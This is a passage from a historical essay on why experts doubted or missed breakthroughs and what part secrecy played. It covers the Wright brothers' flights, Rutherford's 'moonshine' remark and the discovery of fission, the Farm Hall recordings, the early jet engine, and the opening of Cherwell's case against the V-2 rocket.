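| 24 June 1903 | Wilbur lectures again; the text appears in August | Results with the improved 1902 glider |
| December 1903 | The brothers telegraph home after a failed attempt, then make four flights | That they had flown, in often inaccurate press reports |
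| May 1904 | Reporters accept an invitation to a field near Dayton, but the engine fails | Very little |
| September 1904 | The brothers fly their first full circle | An eyewitness account in a beekeeping magazine |
| 5 October 1905 | Wilbur flies 24 miles; the brothers then stop flying | Distances and times, from their letters |
| 12 March 1906 | The brothers send the Aero Club of America a statement | The names of 17 witnesses |
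| May 1908 | They resume flying in North Carolina | Reports from journalists who watched |
| August and September 1908 | Wilbur flies near Le Mans, France, and Orville near Washington | Anyone could watch |

The best-known evidence that the Wright brothers were secretive is the telegram they sent their family after a bad start damaged the rudder on 14 December 1903: "Success assured. Keep quiet." But Kelly argued that American journalists later used secrecy as an excuse for missing the story. The brothers had invited every Dayton and Cincinnati paper to their first trial of 1904, and about a dozen reporters came. The wind was weak and the engine misfired, so the machine rose a few feet and travelled about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, saw no improvement, and did not come back.

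Kelly's defence goes too far. In a letter printed in *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906), Orville explained that he and Wilbur had stopped flying in October 1905 because their flights were attracting attention and they wanted "to prevent the construction of the machine from becoming public". They asked a visitor not to take photographs. East Carolina University describes them as avoiding the press and photographers in 1904 and 1905 for fear of revealing how they controlled the machine. The brothers had no patent until 1906 and were trying to sell the invention to governments.

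These accounts fit together if the brothers were hiding how the machine worked but not the fact that it flew. Anyone who took the train to Dayton in the summer of 1905 could have learned about the flights. Some people who knew of them still missed their importance. Luther Beard, the managing editor of the *Dayton Journal*, often shared a railway car with the brothers. He once asked Orville whether they had really stayed up for five minutes. Orville said they often did, and Beard decided that something so routine was not news. Others at the paper thought of the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont, who had already steered an airship around the Eiffel Tower, and saw nothing special in two local men circling a pasture. They had confused a gas-filled airship with a heavier-than-air machine, so better access to the Wrights' workshop would not have helped them.

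### Who believed the reports

Scientific American, often cited for its disbelief in the Wright brothers' claims, changed its position several times. In June 1904 it reported that the Wright machine had made "a successful flight at Kitty Hawk", and in December 1905 it again credited the brothers with a flight of over half a mile. But it doubted their much longer flights of 1905. Van Hare (2016), in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, quotes the opening of its 13 January 1906 article, which says that the brothers' statements "certainly need some public substantiation".

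The editors then sent a list of questions to the seventeen witnesses the Wrights had named, which the Dayton papers had not done, and eleven replied. In *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, published in Scientific American on 7 April 1906, the editors accepted that the flights had taken place. Their change of position had taken twelve weeks. In December the magazine ran an article titled "Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane".

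The April article also gives the reason for the earlier doubt. Many people found it incredible that a flying machine could operate for nearly six months near a large city without becoming widely known. This was a poor inference, since the flights were little known mainly because local editors did not believe in them. Kelly suspected that passengers on passing trains reasoned the same way, thinking that if the thing overhead were a flying machine, the newspapers would have mentioned it. Each group treated the others' silence as evidence, although nobody had investigated.

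Aeronautical specialists were divided. When members of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain heard Orville's letter in December 1905, their president, Baden Baden-Powell, called it "a remarkable statement" and longed for more details. The following April, the society's journal said that various reports seemed to confirm the flights, but that full confirmation would have to wait while the brothers withheld precise information. The brothers' secrecy explains this suspended judgement well. The leading German aeronautical journal called the reports an American bluff. Almost everyone at the Aero Club in Paris was sceptical, and Kelly adds that many members hoped a Frenchman would be first.

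Most of the believers had some personal link to the brothers. Captain Louis Ferber, a French army officer who experimented with flight, had written to them and knew Chanute. Frank Lahm, an American balloonist in Paris, cabled his family in Ohio to ask for an investigation, and his brother-in-law Henry Weaver went to Dayton in December 1905. It was too late in the year to see a flight, but Weaver talked to neighbours who had seen many. One farmer said he had watched the machine go round until he thought it would never stop. Weaver left completely convinced. Another witness, Manly, came from Langley's camp. According to an editor's note to Wright (1905), *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Manly had told the Aero Club of America about the flights on 14 November. Kelly reports that Manly had visited the field without giving his name.

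Whether people believed the Wright brothers depended less on expertise than on whether they had met the brothers or trusted someone who had. The brothers' low status probably made disbelief easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because newspapers had also mocked Langley, who ran the Smithsonian.

Secrecy best explains the doubts of people who needed a demonstration. In late 1905 the US War Department told the Wrights that it would take no action until a machine had shown "by actual operation" that it could fly level and carry an operator. The brothers already had such a machine but had just stopped flying it. The department was partly responsible for its own mistake, however. It answered a request the Wrights had never made, for money to develop an invention, which suggests that an official had sent them the standard reply to cranks. Officials could also have questioned people who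 had seen the flights, as the magazine did a few months later.

By early 1908 the Army had agreed to pay $25,000 for a Wright machine if it could carry two people for an hour and reach 40 miles an hour. In August, Wilbur's flights in France ended most of the remaining doubt about whether the brothers could fly. Newcomb had moved on to doubting how useful flying would be, a question he had already raised in 1901. *The Limits of Flight*, published in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion in October 1908, contrasted the general belief in very great practical progress with the view Newcomb had published in September.

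## Historical documents: atomic energy and the bomb

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine. Less than twelve years later, the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Unlike Newcomb, an astronomer writing about flight, Rutherford was the world's leading nuclear physicist, so his case bears directly on whether domain experts miss breakthroughs.

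### What Rutherford called moonshine

Several versions of the remark appeared in print. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed A. F., said that Rutherford had given a "timely word of warning" to people who expected power from atomic transmutations, and that such hopes were "the merest moonshine". The London *Times* of 12 September carried a fuller account, reprinted in the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), in which Rutherford says that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists received the discovery, quotes a version with two conditions, "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A press cable in the Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), omits the conditions and reports that experiments had proved the hopes to be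 moonshine.

Nobody can now recover Rutherford's exact words, but if he stated the conditions, his remark was only about the methods of 1933. The phrase "in this way" in the *Times* supports that narrower reading, and so does the subject of the lecture.

Rutherford was discussing a machine that his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built the year before. It accelerated protons and fired them at lithium. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus split it and released about 17 million electron volts (the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles), far more than the proton carried. But a nucleus is a tiny target, and its positive charge repels protons, which are also positive, so nearly all of them missed. Rutherford later put the successful hits at one in 100 million. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much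 energy as they got out.

Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and said his group would keep trying. Rutherford's arithmetic proved more reliable, since nobody has made a useful power source by firing protons at lithium.

The arithmetic did not apply to neutrons, which have no charge and so are not repelled by nuclei. James Chadwick had identified the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, and A. F. wrote in the same article that future experiments were certain to show it to be "a very powerful weapon of research". Rutherford therefore knew about the new tool, but physicists could only make neutrons by the same kind of wasteful bombardment. He revised his forecast in January 1936, after Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had found that slow neutrons were especially good at transforming nuclei. Rutherford told an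 audience that this opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity with little energy. He had correctly identified what was missing before he died in 1937.

The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford foresaw nuclear weapons and deliberately belittled atomic energy to delay them. A little evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. But in a private letter he had also assured an old friend that he slept soundly, and that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. The letter seems to predate the discovery of the neutron, so it does not settle the matter, but Rutherford probably meant what he said in Leicester.

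Other leading physicists agreed with him. Einstein told reporters in 1934 that efforts to release the atom's energy were fruitless, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Some scientists were more optimistic. The chemist Frederick Soddy had been predicting atomic energy since the early 1900s, and Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, told the British Association in 1922 that its release might be humanity's greatest achievement. But Badash and colleagues found that the optimists, like the pessimists, were extrapolating from known processes. The optimists expected better versions of those processes, and turned out to be right for a reason they had not thought of. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau came closer to that reason. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said that it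 looked that way with charged particles, but that if somebody found a neutron-induced reaction that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

### Szilard and the missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after Hitler came to power, had the same idea in London in the autumn of 1933. Rutherford's remark annoyed him. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Szilard later recalled that the idea came to him as he waited at a traffic light on Southampton Row. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to 12 September and the BBC's *A Point of View* to early October. The story rests on his memory many years later, so it may overstate the link to Rutherford.

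Szilard imagined an element whose nucleus would absorb one neutron and emit two. Those two would produce four, and the number would keep doubling, to about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. Such a chain reaction would supply its own neutrons, so nobody would have to spend energy firing each one at a nucleus.

Szilard's reception is weak evidence for the outsider explanation. He was not yet a nuclear physicist when he took a proposal for a chain reaction to Cambridge, and he told his friend Edward Teller, "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office." But the proposal used charged particles, which Rutherford knew hit their targets far too rarely, and he would have had the same reason to reject it from Chadwick. Szilard's habits did him more harm than his lack of standing. British physicists suspected him of wanting money because he took out patents, and according to an article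 in Physics Today (1976), they also found the idea of scientific secrecy "entirely alien".

Szilard filed his first patent application in the spring of 1934 and later assigned the chain reaction idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Publishing it would probably have changed few forecasts, because nobody knew of an element that would work. Szilard's early candidates, beryllium and indium, both failed. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later he cabled the Admiralty to disregard the letter, because two chemists in Berlin had found the reaction he needed.

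Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. That year, Fermi's group fired neutrons at uranium, detected several new kinds of radioactivity, and thought they might be making elements heavier than uranium. Over the next four years, chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen of these, and attributed ten to new heavy elements. Earlier experiments had only chipped small particles off heavy nuclei, so nobody was looking for large fragments.

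In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a product they had taken for radium was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. They hesitated to accept this because it contradicted all previous experience in nuclear physics. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electron volts. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Published measurements had already implied that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy.

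Neither outsiders nor secrecy can explain this surprise, because Hahn was the most experienced radiochemist in the world and his competitors published their results. Experts also accepted the discovery quickly. In California, Robert Oppenheimer first claimed to have proved that fission was impossible. Then he saw its electrical pulses on a colleague's screen and within minutes suggested that it should release neutrons.

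### A field goes quiet

By April 1939, groups in New York and Paris had measured between 2 and 3.5 new neutrons per fission, enough in principle for a chain reaction. Szilard wanted to keep such results from Germany, and he won over several colleagues, including Fermi, who had at first thought a chain reaction too unlikely to justify secrecy. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, Smyth records that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing but that Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused.

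Joliot's group published its neutron count in *Nature* on 22 April. Two days later the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. Within a week, British officials were trying to secure uranium and the German education ministry had called a conference. The open publication had helped to start weapons programmes that were later kept secret.

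Publication continued for about another year, though Smyth notes that some authors held papers back. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee, and by mid-year American self-censorship was working. Some authors still sent papers to the *Physical Review* to establish who had been first, on the understanding that the journal would not print them yet. These papers included two letters from Glenn Seaborg's group on the discovery of plutonium. Bernstein explains in *Secrets* that the details of the discovery stayed out of print until after the war. APS News (2024) reproduces the March 1946 letter in which the journal's editor, John Tate, released 18 withheld papers.

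Withholding one result probably misled the Germans. Physicists at Columbia University found that graphite would work well in a reactor but did not publish the measurement. Kant (2002) reports in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that a misinterpreted measurement by Walther Bothe helped turn the German project away from graphite and towards heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing the Columbia measurement might have led Bothe's colleagues to check his result.

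The US Army took over the American work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project. Its head, General Leslie Groves, divided the work so that most people knew only what their own job required. Many workers at the plants in Tennessee and Washington State first learned what they had been making from the news of Hiroshima. An outside expert judging the state of the field in 1944 had to rely on papers about four years old.

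In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron to set them off. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books describes the paper as being of direct interest to hundreds of working nuclear physicists. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov searched foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for responses to it. He found none, and noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded from this silence that they were building a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

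Flyorov's inference was sound because researchers with nothing to hide would have kept publishing. The Soviet government already had reports from its spies on British work, but any physicist with access to a library could have reasoned as he did.

The Germans had similar clues. Hahn later recalled that papers his American collaborators sent him up to 1940 had shown their interest in fission. His colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker remembered a 1940 letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, at General Electric. Neither man seems to have drawn Flyorov's conclusion. American physicists did notice that German papers on fission were becoming scarce. They were right to suspect a German programme, but the scarcity of papers didn't show how far the work had got, and they greatly overestimated it.

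### Farm Hall

In July 1945 the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Most of them had worked on the German uranium project. The recordings are close to a natural experiment on expert disbelief, because they include the same people discussing the problem before and after they learned that someone had solved it.

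Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had announced the dropping of an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at the table. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records the reaction of Werner Heisenberg, the project's most eminent scientist: "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." The longer extracts edited by Bernstein and Cassidy in *Bomb Apologetics* show how he defended this view. He asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium, and when told it had not, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it" might have bluffed the authorities.

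Hahn said, "I didn't think it would be possible for another twenty years." He wavered more than Heisenberg did. He taunted Heisenberg that the Germans were second-raters and said that if the Americans really had a bomb, they had been very clever in keeping it secret, but he also said he would bet it was a bluff. Harteck took the news more seriously and immediately began to consider how the Americans might have made the material.

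At nine o'clock they all heard the official announcement, and their disbelief ended. They then talked about how the Allies had done it, mostly about the scale of the work. Karl Wirtz had already observed that Germany had one man working on a method of separating isotopes and the Americans might have had ten thousand. Harteck suggested the Americans had built a hundred thousand copies of a laboratory instrument. "Yes, of course, if you do it like that," Heisenberg replied, and cited a workforce of 180,000. He said the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge admired the Americans for daring to risk so many millions. He said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off.

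### Failure as evidence

Heisenberg explained that evening why the news had surprised him. He said that a discovery can surprise anyone, but an invention should surprise only people who had no part in it, and the Germans had been working on this one for five years. He assumed that his own group would have known if a bomb were possible. Bernstein and Cassidy say that the internees had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. The physicist Amand Lucas writes in Europhysics News that before Hiroshima they had talked of escaping and selling their superior knowledge to Russia or Argentina.

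The harder the Germans had tried to build a bomb, the more their failure suggested that it couldn't be done. Suppose a German physicist began with even odds that a determined country could build a bomb during the war. If it was impossible, the German project was certain to fail. If it was possible, a small project might still have had a 98% chance of failing, so its failure should have lowered the physicist's estimate only from 50% to 49%. But if the physicist thought the German team was so strong that it had only a 20% chance of failing if a bomb was possible, the estimate would have dropped to 17%. Kant puts the project at roughly seventy to a hundred scientists, scattered among several institutes, so the first calculation is much closer to the truth.

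This reasoning affected the advice that officials received. Heisenberg said on the night of 6 August that about a year earlier someone from the Foreign Office had told him of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and had asked whether this was possible. He had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he described a July 1944 conversation with a senior SS official, in which he had called an American bomb absolutely possible. He may have given the two officials opposite answers, but the first account is more believable because it fits his reaction at dinner and does him no credit.

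Heisenberg was also doubtful because he greatly overestimated how much material a bomb needed. When Hahn pointed out that Heisenberg had once given a much smaller figure, Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked it out, because he had not believed that anyone could obtain the material in pure form. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose has argued instead that Heisenberg made a faulty calculation in 1940 and that his colleagues accepted it on his authority. Either way, the Germans lacked a sound estimate of the quantity their forecast depended on.

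In Britain, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had made their own estimate in the spring of 1940. According to Lucas, it was too low, but it persuaded the British government to give the project priority and later helped the American one. On 14 August, about a week after learning that a bomb was possible, Heisenberg presented the other internees with the outline of a proper calculation for a problem he had neglected or got wrong for years.

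Secrecy therefore passes the test for this case. One news bulletin with hardly any technical content changed the Germans' minds, so they would surely have changed them earlier if they had known about the American plants. But their confidence came from an unchecked estimate and too high an opinion of their own project, not from American secrecy.

### How far to trust the transcripts

The internees soon began to agree on a more flattering story. On the first evening Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not built a bomb because they had not wanted to, "on principle". Hahn said he did not believe this, and Bagge later called it absurd. By 8 August the group had written in a memorandum that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Max von Laue, who had done no fission research, recalled in 1959 that the others had developed their *Lesart*, or version of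 events, in conversations at the table, with Weizsäcker leading. He said he had not heard anyone raise an ethical point of view.

The remarks at dinner deserve more weight than the later ones because the speakers had not had time to prepare a defence. They are also hard to reconcile with the *Lesart*, because scientists who knew how to build a bomb and had chosen not to would have had little reason to doubt that the Americans could build one. The men do not seem to have suspected that there were microphones, since Walther Gerlach, who had administered the project, warned a colleague against saying certain things in front of the two Englishmen in the house.

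Even the first reactions should be read with some caution. In wartime, it was reasonable to suspect a false announcement meant to frighten Japan into surrender, and Heisenberg had his pride to protect. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) also explains that the British transcribed only the parts they thought important, reused the recording disks, and kept most of the text only in English translation. The speakers' tone of voice is lost, so some remarks may have been less serious than they look in print.

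Another objection is that the Germans did not really miss the breakthrough, because they knew the principle and were wrong only about its industrial scale. Much of this is right. In June 1942 they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that with the resources at hand they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years. This was a sensible forecast for Germany, since the Americans needed about three years from that date with a vastly larger effort. The Germans went wrong when they applied the forecast to an enemy with different resources. Bohr had made a similar mistake in April 1939. He was roughly right that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", but he assumed that no country would make that effort and concluded that nobody would build one.

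The Allied scientists had not foreseen the scale either. In his August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted, Einstein did not ask for government money for the research. The military provided $6,000 in early 1940, and the project eventually cost $2 billion, more than 300,000 times as much. The Germans took their early estimate as a reason not to try, but the Allies kept working and learned what a bomb would require.

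Later on the night of 6 August, Wirtz and Weizsäcker discussed whether the Russians could discover the secret and decided that they would not succeed in under ten years. Heisenberg, talking to Hahn, thought that Landau and other good Soviet physicists could do it too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years later, in August 1949, with the help of information from spies.

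## Historical documents: the jet engine and the V-2 rocket

Between the wars, aircraft engineers misjudged the jet engine much as Rutherford had misjudged atomic energy, and in 1943 Winston Churchill's scientific adviser made a similar mistake about the German V-2 rocket. In each case the experts applied figures that were roughly right for a familiar machine to an unfamiliar one. Governments kept both machines secret, but much of the doubt came before the secrecy.

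### Two kinds of aircraft engine

In the piston engine of a 1930s aircraft, every step happened in the same cylinder, one after another. The piston moved down to draw in air and petrol, then up to compress the mixture. The burning mixture drove the piston down again, and on the fourth stroke the piston pushed out the exhaust. A crankshaft turned this up-and-down motion into rotation, which drove a propeller that threw air backwards. Designers who wanted more speed added cylinders. For flight at high altitude, where the air is thin, they added a supercharger, a pump that packs more air into the cylinders, and then had to add more cooling. By the mid-1930s the piston engine was "a mind-boggling example of mechanical complexity", according to Dawson (1991) in *Engines and Innovation*, a history of an American engine laboratory.

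In a turbojet, the same steps run continuously, each in its own part of the engine. Air enters at the front, and a spinning compressor squeezes it. Fuel burns in the compressed air. The hot gas then rushes through a turbine, a wheel of blades on the same shaft as the compressor. The turbine takes just enough energy from the gas to keep the compressor turning, and the rest leaves in a fast jet that pushes the aircraft forward.

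### Forecasts from the piston age

Edgar Buckingham, of the US National Bureau of Standards, compared jet propulsion with the propeller for the US Air Service in 1923. He found that at the highest speeds of the time, no more than 250 miles an hour, a jet would burn five times as much fuel as an engine with a propeller. He also expected the jet's weight and complexity to make flight impossible, and he recommended no further research. He conceded only that a jet might have some future if engineers could find a way to increase its thrust.

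A jet is wasteful at low speed because it throws a small amount of air backwards very fast and leaves much of its energy behind in the wake. If an aircraft flies at speed v and the jet leaves the engine at speed w, the share of the jet's energy that helps move the aircraft is 2v / (v + w). With an illustrative jet speed of 1,200 miles an hour, the share is 34% at 250 miles an hour and 67% at 600. The penalty Buckingham calculated would therefore have shrunk as aircraft got faster, even if nobody improved the engine. His figure was reasonable for 1923, but a poor reason to stop research unless aircraft were going to stay slow.

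Practical experience seemed to confirm the pessimism. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* reports that the gas turbines of Sanford Moss of General Electric, the leading American researcher in the field, had always used at least four times as much fuel per horsepower as a piston engine. He gave up and used turbines to drive superchargers, so one of the people best placed to develop a jet was improving the piston engine instead.

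In 1933 Roy Fedden, an engineer at the Bristol Aeroplane Company in England, published an article called "Next Decade's Aero Engines Will Be Advanced But Not Radical", in which he wrote, "I do not anticipate any radical changes". He thought a radically different engine, if one came, would probably appear in cars first. Dawson calls the prediction wide of the mark, which is a little harsh. British squadrons received their first jet fighters in July 1944, eleven years after the article, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982). Fedden was right about the engines air forces would be using ten years later, but wrong about what engineers would have built by then and about a radical engine appearing first in cars.

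The US National Academy of Sciences' committee on gas turbines has a worse reputation than it deserves, and is a weak example of experts who could not imagine the technology working. MIT's *Early Gas Turbine History* quotes it under the heading "No future for aircraft gas turbine engines", but the Navy had asked about ships, as the title of the committee's report of 10 June 1940, *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion*, shows. Two naval officers, Simpson and Sawyer (1950), recall in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* that an officer's enthusiastic report on Swiss turbines had prompted the inquiry. After almost two years of study, the committee recommended a naval programme and the construction of a turbine that could run continuously at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit. The Navy placed its first contract that December.

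### Why Whittle expected it to work

Frank Whittle, a British air force officer and pilot, was on an instructors' course when he thought of using a gas turbine to produce a jet, and he applied for a patent in January 1930. In his lecture to mechanical engineers, *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, Whittle (1945) explains why most specialists thought such engines hopeless. The metals of the time limited how hot the gas could be, and so how much work the turbine could get from it. The compressor used up a large part of that work, and losses in both machines could use up the rest.

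Suppose a perfect turbine would produce 200 units of work from the hot gas, and a perfect compressor would need 100. If both have efficiency e, the turbine delivers 200e and the compressor needs 100/e. At an efficiency of 70%, the turbine delivers 140 and the compressor needs 143, so the engine cannot keep itself turning. At 80%, the turbine delivers 160 and the compressor needs 125, which leaves 35 units.

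Whittle thought engineers had "a curious tendency to take it for granted" that the efficiencies of existing machines were inevitable. He was convinced that much better ones were possible. He also saw three advantages that a turbine would have in an aircraft and nowhere else. The first was cold. Squeezing air by a given ratio takes less work when the air is colder, and at 70,000 feet it is so cold that the compressor needs about a quarter less work than on the ground. In the example, this makes the following difference:

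| Efficiency of compressor and turbine | Work to spare on the ground | Work to spare at 70,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | −24 | 15 |
| 70% | −3 | 33 |
| 80% | 35 | 66 |

The second advantage was that a fast aircraft rams air into its engine, which does part of the compression with little loss. The third was that the turbine only had to drive the compressor. The gas expanded the rest of the way in the nozzle, where turbine losses could not affect it. An engineer who judged the idea by how turbines had performed on the ground would have missed all three advantages.

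The Air Ministry turned Whittle down because it judged the practical difficulties of a gas turbine too great, and the firms he approached in 1930 mostly agreed. He gave up hope of building the engine and let the patent lapse. In 1935 two former officers persuaded him to try again, and a company started the following year with £2,000.

The sceptics were right about the difficulties. Whittle had assumed a compressor efficiency of 80%, but the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65%. Most of the oil-burner firms he spoke to thought his requirements for the combustion chamber were far too strict. When the engine first ran, on 12 April 1937, it accelerated out of control to about half its design speed. The compressor performed far below expectations, and that summer the engine never exceeded 13,600 revolutions a minute, against a planned 17,750. These faults took years to correct, but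 none of them meant that the engine could never fly.

In Germany, Hans von Ohain, a physics student at Göttingen, had come up with a similar design without knowing of Whittle's patent. He disliked the stop-and-start cycle of the piston engine and reasoned that an engine that burned fuel continuously would be smoother, lighter and more powerful. The aircraft builder Ernst Heinkel hired him in 1936, and on 27 August 1939 a Heinkel aircraft made the first flight on jet power alone.

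Neither inventor worked in the engine industry, and Dawson argues that this freed them from habits the industry had inherited from car engines. Junkers, another German aircraft builder, also began a jet in its airframe department. After a merger gave the company an engine division, the head of the project kept the work secret from the division's engineers because he thought them too cautious. These cases are good evidence that outsiders were readier to try the idea, but they do not show that experts rejected it because it came from outsiders. The Air Ministry objected to the gas turbine itself, and would have objected to it even if Fedden had proposed it. Insiders were also trying gas turbines. At Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, A. A. Griffith had worked for years on turbines to drive a propeller, with limited success.

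### Whether theory gave a warning

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Edward Constant argued that the inventors of the jet engine were responding to what he called a presumptive anomaly. The piston engine and propeller were still improving every year, but aerodynamic theory showed that they would fail under conditions aircraft would soon reach.

The trouble was at the propeller tips, which move forward with the aircraft while they spin. The tips of a ten-foot propeller turning 25 times a second travel around the circle at about 785 feet per second. This motion is at right angles to the aircraft's forward motion, so the two speeds combine by Pythagoras' theorem. At 250 miles an hour the tips move through the air at about 870 feet per second, and at 500 miles an hour at about 1,070. The speed of sound at 30,000 feet is about 995 feet per second, and a propeller loses much of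 its efficiency as its blades approach that speed. A smaller or slower-turning propeller only postpones the problem, because the forward speed alone eventually becomes too high.

The necessary theory was public. At a congress in Rome in 1935, leading aerodynamicists seriously discussed flight at and beyond the speed of sound, and the German Adolf Busemann proposed swept-back wings for such speeds. Engine makers took no notice, though von Ohain later said that "it should have scared the hell out of them". By 1939, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, air compressing over the wings was already endangering the fastest aircraft.

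Dawson objects that there is little evidence any of this guided Whittle or von Ohain. She argues that they chose the turbojet because it was simple and suited to flight. Whittle's lecture mostly supports her, since none of the reasons he lists there concerns propellers. But even if he did not start from the old engine's failure, he was thinking about a kind of flight for which it was useless. He designed his first engine for a small aircraft that would fly at 600 miles an hour at about 70,000 feet, far beyond what a propeller could manage, and two of the three advantages he lists grow with speed or height.

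Dawson's objection is about what the inventors were thinking, and a forecaster can use Constant's idea without settling that question. An engineer in 1935 could have done the propeller calculation and concluded that the piston engine was approaching the top of its S-curve, even if it was selling well. The calculation would not have shown that the turbojet would replace it, or when.

### Keeping the secret from allies

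Secrecy cannot explain the early dismissals. There was nothing to hide when Buckingham wrote. In 1933, Whittle's patent was public and he had stopped trying to build the engine. Secrecy mattered later, and it harmed Britain's American allies most.

The British told the Americans very little in 1940. General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army's air forces, learned about Whittle's engine in England in April 1941, shortly before it first flew. Britain agreed to hand over the plans on condition that very few people knew of them, and Arnold chose General Electric to copy the engine.

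Meanwhile, a special committee of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research body, was trying to work out how the country should develop jet propulsion. In June 1941 the engineer William Durand, who led the committee, could tell the members only that the British had some form of jet propulsion. They did not know that Whittle had used a simple centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards from a spinning disc. They backed three designs with the more difficult axial compressor, which pushes air through many rows of blades, and engineers struggled for years with blades that vibrated and broke. Axial compressors eventually prevailed, but they took longer to develop, which was a disadvantage in wartime.

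The committee also supported a hybrid engine designed by Eastman Jacobs of NACA, in which an ordinary piston engine drove the compressor and fuel burned in the air behind it. When the Army proposed wind-tunnel tests of the aircraft it was building for the British engine, Arnold refused to let NACA do them. That aircraft flew in October 1942, and the Army cancelled the Jacobs project a few months later. An officer could not brief the staff of NACA's new engine laboratory in Cleveland until 1943, and then could brief only eight of them. Lockheed had been designing its own jet since the end of 1940, and learned in May 1943 that British jets had been flying for two years.

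Better information did change some minds, but others needed to see the engine run. In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who chaired NACA and had liked the Jacobs design, told Arnold that Whittle's engine was far more advanced and should be produced without delay. The engineers at General Electric had the plans and a reassembled engine in front of them, but a British colleague recalled that "the Americans wouldn't believe it would work" until he started it.

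Some Americans had also heard the theory much earlier. The magazine's history of the jet race describes how Vladimir Pavlecka, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, proposed a gas turbine in the mid-1930s. Specialists at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied that it would not work, and would be of no use if it did. In 1940 Army engineers called the idea nonsense, and a naval officer asked how he was supposed to fly fire-spitting aircraft from wooden decks. Much of this account rests on Pavlecka's own recollections, but it fits the written forecasts. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, a thesis on NACA, puts most of the blame on the organisation, which concentrated on improving existing technology and stifled junior staff who might have studied jets. Secrecy led the Americans to duplicate perhaps two years of work, but it played no part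 in their failure to start work on jets in the 1930s.

### Lord Cherwell's impossible rocket

By the spring of 1943, agents and prisoners of war had told the British that Germany was testing a long-range rocket, and several reports mentioned Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. On 29 June, Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the investigation, told Churchill and the Defence Committee that new aerial photographs proved the rocket existed. The physicist Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, argued that it did not. The rocket, later known as the V-2, had made its first successful flight almost nine months earlier, travelling about 120 miles.

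*The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, summarises the meeting, and an unsigned article on the site Weapons and Warfare gives more of Cherwell's reasoning. The account of his reasoning below adds the engineering background.

1. The rocket would burn solid fuel. British rockets used cordite, the explosive that also drove shells out of guns, and an enormous charge would be necessary to carry a warhead to London.

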